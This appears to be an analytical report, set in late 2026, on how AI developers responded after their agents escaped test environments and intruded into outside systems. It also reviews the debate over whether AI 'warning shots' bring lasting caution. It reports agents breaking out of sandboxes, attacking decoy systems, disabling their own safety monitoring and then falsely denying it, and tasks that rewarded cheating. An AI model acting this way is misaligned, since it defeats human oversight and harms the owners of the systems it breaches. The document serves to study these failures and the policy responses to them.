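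Anthropic's fixes were fairly specific. It installed software that blocks a suspected escape before the model can act, ends the test and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, because models look for other routes when a task can't be solved. It also advised testers to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. This last change addresses a likely cause of the incidents and takes almost no effort, so it is closer to recalibration than a general slowdown would be. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its tests and most of the training it had paused, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

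Much of Anthropic's other safety work had begun earlier. In April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had frozen changes to its training tasks for roughly a month because many of the tasks rewarded cheating. But in February it had dropped a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted.

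### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI went further than Anthropic for a few weeks. Right after the intrusion, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then allowed them to resume case by case. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It announced these pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), less than six weeks after disclosing its part in the intrusion, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

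The intrusion was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, could carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance. Political pressure was growing. Just over a week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, TechSpot noted. Several senior safety staff had also left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) includes his remarks and reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

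OpenAI said it restarted the run after putting new safety requirements in place, so ending the pause doesn't mean it forgot the failure. Those requirements matter more than the length of the delay. The most promising one is that staff are expected to pause work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. In June, they let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Staff must now justify continuing rather than stopping, a change the Rogers Commission had also wanted NASA to make after Challenger.

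OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with new software, this is useful evidence, but each company ran the check itself, on a failure it already understood. Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned fixes from the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). By contrast, the board that investigated the loss of Columbia could examine NASA's budget, contracts and management as well as the foam.

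OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks the models had faced in July, adding decoy systems they could attack instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, which suggests it had not just become more timid. The improvement may be real, but OpenAI designed the test around a known failure. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was also harder to monitor, because its written reasoning revealed less about possible misbehaviour. Much of OpenAI's new monitoring depends on reading that reasoning.

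Fortune (2026) reported that, before the pause, some safety experts thought OpenAI's own policy might already have required one, because the models in the intrusion seemed to have crossed a danger threshold. Such a policy doesn't bind a company as a law does, because the company decides whether a threshold applies and can rewrite the policy, as OpenAI was doing in August and Anthropic had done in February.

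### July to December

The timeline sets signs of caution beside signs that companies carried on as before.

| 2026 | Caution | Business as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic stop risky tests; lab employees ask for tools to slow AI | |
| August | OpenAI delays Astra and pauses some training | Anthropic says it needs no pause; OpenAI restarts its largest run on the 28th |
| September | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Sanders and Casar propose a ban on superintelligence; companies sign a White House accord on the 29th | OpenAI releases Astra on the 3rd; outsiders expose an incident OpenAI had kept quiet; Australia learns of a June breach |
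| October | OpenAI has published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the 16th | OpenAI describes agents that weakened its monitoring on the 20th; technology companies' spending commitments pass $3 trillion |
| November | Casar makes a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress | Anthropic and Google release new leading models |
| December | White House sets deadlines for safety teams and auditors | |

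OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six weeks after it disclosed the intrusion. Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their own models in the same week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). These releases show that caution in August had little visible effect on the pace of releases by autumn, though, like Waymo's growth after Cruise closed, they do not prove that anyone was careless.

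Spending is a weaker sign. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) counts commitments by five companies, including leases of up to 30 years. The companies probably decided on many of these projects before July, and they could not easily cancel them after one incident.

### Incidents that came to light later

More incidents emerged during the summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during security tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that Meta also reported escapes from test environments. In early September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another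 incident* reports that the company said it had kept quiet because the incident resembled others it had already shared. Days later, Fortune (2026) found that agents had reached 12 more websites than OpenAI had disclosed.

OpenAI had already promised a framework for reporting such incidents. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). This is a large improvement on the five superficial company responses that Richards and colleagues found in an entire incident database, but the reporting followed exposure by outsiders and remains voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events, and he wants legislators to extend them.

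Australia's experience supports his point. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

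Most of the 19 published cases dated from May or June, before the intrusion became public, so the growing list is little evidence of whether agents misbehaved more or less often after OpenAI changed its practices. The two cases OpenAI described on 20 October are more informative because they were recent. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The company had made monitoring central to its new safeguards only two months earlier.

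### Which responses the intrusion caused

A response that was already under way cannot count as a lesson from the intrusion, though the intrusion may have speeded it up.

| Response | Kind | Did the intrusion cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on research runs | Practice | Yes |
| OpenAI's training pause | Practice, mostly ended | Partly; Astra's abilities were the other stated reason |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Practice | Partly; it extended an existing programme |
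| Anthropic's review and new testing standards | Practice | Yes |
| Anthropic's security drive | Practice | No; it began in April |
| Employees' letter on slowing AI | Statement | Unclear |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown | Statement | Unclear; he had warned of the dangers in January |
| OpenAI's published cases | Voluntary practice | Partly; exposure of the wiki incident added pressure |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | It followed within two days, so drafting had probably begun earlier |
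| Sanders–Casar bill | Bill | Unclear; both were already calling for action by August |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Probably not alone; government testing plans date from June |

The intrusion most clearly changed practices inside two companies. Proposals to bind every developer were still bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, and it had not become law by December, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The clearest example of compulsion came in June, before the intrusion, when the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models. It lifted the controls about two weeks later.

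The White House accord is voluntary but has deadlines. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. OpenAI already had a group of safety leaders who review its models, so auditors may add more there than a new safety team would. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors could have the same reason to be lenient that the credit rating agencies had. Gabriel Weil raises this problem with private safety checks in an article described in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, and proposes compulsory insurance instead. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which charges careless plants more, is a working example.

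### Did experts change their minds?

No survey appears to have asked the same AI experts about these risks before and after July. The closest thing is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development if necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

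The letter does not show how many of its signatories would have signed in June, before the intrusion. It focused mainly on the possibility that AI might soon automate AI research, rather than on models escaping from tests. Anthropic, whose leaders were already worried, accounted for 533 of the signatures, or 47%. Amodei had written in January that AI was so valuable that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Signing also required little, because the letter asked for the means to slow down without committing anyone to do so. OpenAI endorsed it as a company but placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A June survey found that 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, but it covered the public rather than experts and predated the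 intrusion.

Anthropic changed its diagnosis of its own incidents between its two reports, though perhaps not its general opinion. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, since the models had been told they were in a simulation. On 31 August it said that security had failed but that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Tetlock's experts usually defended their first account of a failure, so it is encouraging that Anthropic blamed its own models more after a month of investigation.

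A better measure would follow individuals, as the Duke survey did with finance chiefs. AI Impacts could ask the researchers who answered its 2023 survey how likely they now think it is that developers will lose control of a model, and compare each person's new answer with their old one. It could also ask for a forecast with a date, such as the number of serious escapes in 2027, and later check whether the more worried researchers were more accurate.

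### What five months can show

The five months since the intrusion are long enough to show only that the correction did not fade within weeks. Ly found that emergency doctors' extra testing for blood clots was clearly detectable for only ten days, while OpenAI was still describing stricter controls six weeks after the intrusion and still publishing reports of incidents in October. The correction could still fade more slowly. People who have just been through a flood also stay insured for the first few months, and NASA did not begin cutting the shuttle's costs until five years after Challenger.

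AI developers may run many tests in five months. Suppose Anthropic ran another 141,006 security tests with its new safeguards, monitored every one, and found no break-ins. If break-ins still occurred at the old rate of six per 141,006 runs, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 400. However, four of those six runs involved the same target, so it is safer to count three separate incidents, which makes the chance about 1 in 20. Developers could therefore learn within months whether their new controls work, if they check every run and the newer models do not behave very differently. Outsiders could learn this too if companies published the number of runs along with the number of incidents.

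Testing in 2026 cannot show whether companies will keep paying for the controls. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company could reduce monitoring quietly, one project at a time, without the publicity of announcing a training pause, and each reduction would make research cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when they adopted these safeguards, and Freedman told Axios that market pressure would help decide how long the safeguards lasted. The minimum standards due on 31 January 2027 could make a later retreat visible by requiring each company to report annually what share of its riskiest runs it monitors.

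## The dispute over whether an AI warning shot would bring lasting caution

The July 2026 intrusion killed nobody, and its effects are too recent to show how long caution lasts. People who disagree about what a worse AI disaster would do therefore argue mainly from disasters in other fields. Most of them set out their views before July 2026, in online posts and replies to one another, and often draw opposite lessons from the same event.

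### The hopeful case: somebody to blame

A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People react more strongly to harm they can blame on an industry than to harm from nature.
2. A major AI disaster would probably have an obvious culprit, such as a large technology company that many people already dislike.
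3. Politicians would compete to condemn that company and to regulate others like it.
4. Even badly designed regulation can make an industry's work too expensive to continue.

The main precedent for lasting caution is Three Mile Island. lc says the regulation that followed made new American reactors uneconomic, though utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident. COVID-19 killed millions, but most people saw it as a natural disaster with only dull institutional failures behind it. lc expects the response to an AI disaster to look more like the response to September 11, which brought new agencies, bigger budgets and a war in a country that was not behind the attacks.

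The second premise is the easiest to attack. One reader imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, after which some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later the evidence points to an AI, but the disaster is no longer news and nobody knows which AI it was. lc meant a more obvious case, in which a company sells an AI agent that people install in infrastructure and military equipment, and many copies openly turn on their users.

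The fourth premise depends on what hardware advanced AI needs. If it needs huge data centres full of specialised chips, a government can find and restrict the few companies that can afford them. If somebody can eventually build it on an old laptop, regulation will achieve little. Restricted projects could also move abroad or continue in secret.

lc predicts less AI research, not wiser decisions about it, and agrees with critics that governments would probably still handle the hardest safety problems badly. In the terms used here, lc expects an AI disaster to chasten the industry.

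### The sceptical case: COVID-19 as a rehearsal

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares argued that if governments would not ban gain-of-function research even after a pandemic, they would hardly restrain AI. Such research can make viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them. He thought a ban should have been easy because the field had few researchers, little funding and, in his view, little benefit. With AI, the commercial pressure is enormous and the danger is harder to explain. In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy first, as practice. More than a year later, he judged that reformers had achieved "approximately nothing".

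Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument in 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that around 2010 people said the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI models had since done both in tests, and most people had shrugged. They also argue that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could blame something other than the pursuit of superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

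COVID-19 is weaker evidence than Soares suggests. lc's argument requires a clear culprit, and gain-of-function research never became one because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory. Reform also came, though slowly. Governments revised the international health rules in 2024 and adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, although the agreement has no means of enforcement and the United States is not part of it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* concedes in a note that by 2025, five years after the pandemic began, the American government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research.

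Readers of Soares's post also objected that he had generalised from one case. They pointed to September 11, the repair of computer systems before the year 2000, and the programme that tracks dangerous asteroids. The last two count most against his argument because governments acted before any disaster. One reader who had worked on British pandemic policy had found officials easy to influence. Soares's side replied that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do much better than they ever have. If so, his conclusion survives the objection, but COVID-19 adds little support to it.

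Records of AI incidents support the sceptics, at least for small events. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) looked for various kinds of repair after roughly 1,060 recorded incidents. It found changes to the design or development of an AI system after 10.6% of them and changes to a law or policy after 7.5%. The second figure includes modest steps, such as TikTok translating its privacy policy into Dutch. Most of these incidents were far too minor to count as warning shots, so the percentages are a poor guide to how people would respond to a disaster.

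### Attention fades, but laws can remain

Political scientists studied how governments respond to alarming events long before anyone applied the question to AI. In 1972 Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle", which *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists before testing the idea. In the first stage, a problem exists but few people other than experts notice it. In the second, an event alarms the public, which demands a quick solution. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost. Interest declines in the fourth, and in the fifth the issue settles at a low level of attention.

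Downs thought conditions were usually worst in the first stage, before the public noticed. If AI models keep improving, though, the danger from them may be greatest after people have lost interest.

The 1985 study found that government organisations were most active when public concern peaked or just after. An alarm therefore leaves a short time to create agencies and rules that might outlast it.

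Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that draw the attention of the public and officials at the same time. His *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) examines whether such events bring lasting caution by tracing American policy on earthquakes and hurricanes, including mitigation, which is work such as stronger building codes that reduces damage in advance. After several disasters, Congress wrote mitigation into law, most notably in 1988 and 2000. But from 1988 to mid-1996, spending under the main mitigation programme was less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief. Birkland concluded that officials' behaviour had not changed. They gained more politically from handing out relief quickly than from preventing damage that voters would never see.

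One mitigation programme seemed to work but did not last. The federal emergency agency created Project Impact in 1997 to help towns prepare for disasters. When an earthquake struck near Seattle in 2001, supporters credited the programme with limiting the damage. The Bush administration ended it the same year, calling it ineffective. Birkland thinks the programme was easy to end partly because the agency's director had started it without a mandate from Congress, and partly because few local supporters fought for it. The White House accord that AI companies signed in 2026 shares the first weakness, because no act of Congress backs it.

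After September 11, terrorism displaced natural hazards on the government's agenda, and much of the progress in mitigating those hazards was lost. A new focusing event can therefore undo the lessons of an earlier one. An AI disaster might do the same if, for example, it made officials neglect bioweapons made without AI.

Interest in mitigation survived mainly among disaster professionals. The gap between what they knew and what governments did about earthquakes was widest outside California, where fewer people saw earthquakes as a threat. Birkland's book also covers aviation security and September 11. According to a review by HECSA Library (2008), its last chapter concludes that across all these disasters governments were not really learning, because little real policy change followed.

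Even a careful investigation may not change policy. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network describes cases in which thorough investigations led to no change because of cost, delay or political opposition. In other cases policy changed, but not because of the investigation. For example, Congress and the president created the Department of Homeland Security two days before they set up the commission to investigate September 11.

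### What would have to be in place

Some writers take a position between the hopeful and sceptical ones. They think the effect of a warning shot depends on conditions, most of which have to exist beforehand, but they disagree about which conditions matter most.

According to Ark's *Lessons of Disaster*, a bookseller's description of Birkland's book, he looks at organised politics, including media attention, importance to a large part of the public, advocacy groups, and existing policy ideas. A reader who replied to Soares looked more at the people in power. The reader's list includes whether the danger could affect decision-makers personally, whether the harm comes at a definite moment, whether it makes a good political story, and whether influential advisers and workable options are available.

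Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, focuses on the public in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have accepted another explanation or lost interest. Elmore thinks a disaster will move people only if they already understand what it would mean. She left her job and started her group within months of first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, but she had already spent years studying how hard it should be for a computer to talk.

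Four conditions cover much of what these lists require: surprise, clear attribution to AI, hostility towards further development, and a policy ready for adoption. People may be less surprised by AI incidents as they get used to them. Hostility is an awkward condition because it is hard to observe before the event and is already a large part of the response the lists are meant to predict. The other three are easier to check in advance, at least for a specified kind of disaster.

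Past international responses offer a rough test of two of the conditions.

| Event | Was the cause clear? | What was ready? | Main international response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic ozone hole, found in 1985 | Strongly suspected | A UN framework, and substitutes for the harmful chemicals | A binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | A UN-linked nuclear agency that could draft treaties | Two binding treaties within five months |
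| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | The same agency | A non-binding plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Disputed | A UN health agency and older rules | A limited agreement in 2025 |

The first two cases and the last fit the theory, but Fukushima does not. Its cause was clear and the nuclear agency was ready, yet governments agreed only to a voluntary plan, possibly because Chernobyl had already led to the most obvious treaties, on warning other countries and helping them after an accident. Clear attribution and preparation may therefore be necessary for a fast, binding response, but they do not seem to be sufficient.

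By these standards, the world was better prepared for an AI disaster in late 2026 than when Soares wrote. Bills were before Congress, and several governments had institutes that tested AI models. But AI still had no international body with the standing that the nuclear agency had in 1986.

### Does fixing small failures prove that failures are fixable?

Each time a company repairs a misbehaving model, its staff may become more confident that they can repair the next one. A successful repair justifies more confidence only if it would have been less likely had they been wrong. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that today's repair methods would also work on much more powerful systems. If she expects the company to fix 95% of small faults whether or not the methods would carry over, 20 successful repairs in a row should leave her at 50%. If she expects it to fix 95% when the methods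 would carry over but only 90% when they wouldn't, the same 20 repairs should raise her confidence to about 75%.

A record of successful repairs is evidence only if it would have looked different in the dangerous case. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would have looked much the same. They contrast AI companies with NASA after the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Engineers understood every part of the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, they write, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. OpenAI's work on flattery partly fits this description, because flattering replies became less common but did not disappear.

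The best reply is that some AI failures do have causes people can find. OpenAI traced the worst of the flattery to the weight it had given users' ratings, and Anthropic traced its escapes in 2026 partly to a misconfigured network. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied real crashes and found faults nobody had predicted. A company that wants credit for a repair should therefore explain the cause and predict where else the fault will appear. If it then finds the fault there, the repair is better evidence about future systems than 20 patches that merely stopped a complaint.

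### Could an alarm speed up the race?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. An American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but it frightened the public. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 essay, describes the government's response. Congress had given the National Science Foundation only $3.5 million in its first full year, about a tenth of what its chief advocate had proposed. Less than a year after the launch, Congress passed a law that put large sums into science education, and by 1959 the foundation's budget was three times its level before Sputnik. The alarm lasted for years and made the United States compete harder.

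The essay's author worries that Americans now have no shared fear like the one Sputnik confirmed. Some people fear job losses, others surveillance or extinction, and each group may respond only to a warning about the danger it already fears.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race to build human-level AI to argue that a warning shot alone would change little. A simplified version shows why. Let *V* be the value of winning and *D* the cost of a disaster, which both companies suffer whoever causes it. Let *s* be the chance that a company's own system is safe and *r* the chance that its rival's is. The loser of the race gains nothing. The company expects

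- *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* if it finishes first, and
- −(1 − *r*)*D* if its rival does.

The advantage of finishing first is the difference between them, *sV* + (*s* − *r*)*D*. If the systems are equally safe, *D* drops out, so a company that learns that disasters are worse than it thought has as much reason to race as before. The table uses a prize of 100 and a 90% chance that each system is safe.

| | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
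|---|---|---|
| Finish first | 80 | −10 |
| Rival finishes first | −10 | −100 |
| Advantage of finishing first | 90 | 90 |
| Race with an even chance of winning | 35 | −55 |
| Both companies stop | 0 | 0 |

A warning shot makes a company race harder if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. For example, if its system is given a 95% chance of being safe, the greater harm from a disaster raises the company's advantage from 100 to 145. Both companies may believe their own system is the safer one, although they cannot both be right.

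The reply is in the last two rows. Before the warning, both companies would rather race than stop. Afterwards, both would rather stop if each can be sure the other will. The warning gives a company that has to act alone no reason to stop, but it creates support for an enforceable agreement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* itself makes an exception for liability. In this example, a penalty of 900 for whoever causes a disaster would cancel the whole advantage of finishing first. A real company might go bankrupt before paying that much, which is one argument for compulsory insurance.

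Sputnik may also be the wrong comparison for an accident, because it was a rival's success and proved that the technology worked. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made both sides afraid of what their own weapons might do. Within a year they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, although they kept building missiles. An AI that escapes from a test resembles both events, because the escape reveals both a failure of control and how capable the model is. Officials might restrict such models, or they might want one of their own.

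### What quiet after a restriction can prove

If governments respond to a warning shot by limiting AI development, and several years then pass without a serious incident, companies will say that the limits are no longer needed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how an agreement on such limits might end. He assumes that the agreement caps the computing power used to train a model, and that governments raise the cap when certain conditions are met, possibly including an absence of AI incidents.

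Finke regards a period without incidents as only weak evidence that a higher cap would be safe, because the models allowed under the current cap may behave well even if larger ones would not. Uber's low-speed tests after the Tempe crash had the same limitation. Opponents of raising the cap could also cause incidents on purpose to keep it in place.

If the permitted models keep causing harm, that is still a good reason not to allow stronger ones, and it is better evidence than a lack of incidents would be for allowing them. One database that Finke cites counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a year with few incidents would at least be noticeable.

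The usual alternative is to test directly whether stronger models would be safe, but a test can also be too easy. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They often got harmful answers from it, but no tester succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

A fixed end date avoids arguments about evidence, but companies can spend the waiting period preparing to expand as soon as it ends. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. They could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four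 months' notice.

None of the weapons and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the whole agreement should lapse. Most instead set out how a country may leave. An AI agreement like these could collapse once people stopped worrying, even if nobody had shown that the danger was over. Finke's plan would not prevent this, since governments could still refuse to extend it. But it would give them a written standard to argue about, agreed by people who still remembered why they had imposed the cap.

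### Forecasts of how people would react

Few people have put numbers on this question. One reader replying to *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* cited a prediction market on whether a prominent event would lead mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028. The market stood at 7%. That figure combines the chance that such an event happens with the chance that it changes minds, so it doesn't necessarily show strong scepticism about the effect of a warning shot. If traders thought a suitable event had a 10% chance of happening, 7% would mean they gave it a 70% chance of changing minds if it did.

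Another participant in these debates considered an AI catastrophe that killed at least a million people in or near the rich world and that everyone attributed to AI. This person thought there was a more than 75% chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for a month, and a more than 50% chance that it would stop for a year. If the chances were exactly 75% and 50%, about a third of the pauses that lasted a month would end within the year.

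Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, wrote in the replies to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* that a warning shot could plausibly either delay advanced AI or bring it sooner. He was more confident that it would not lead a civilisation that was badly mishandling the problem to handle it reasonably well. If a disaster did seem to have that effect, he would expect that the world had already been close to success.
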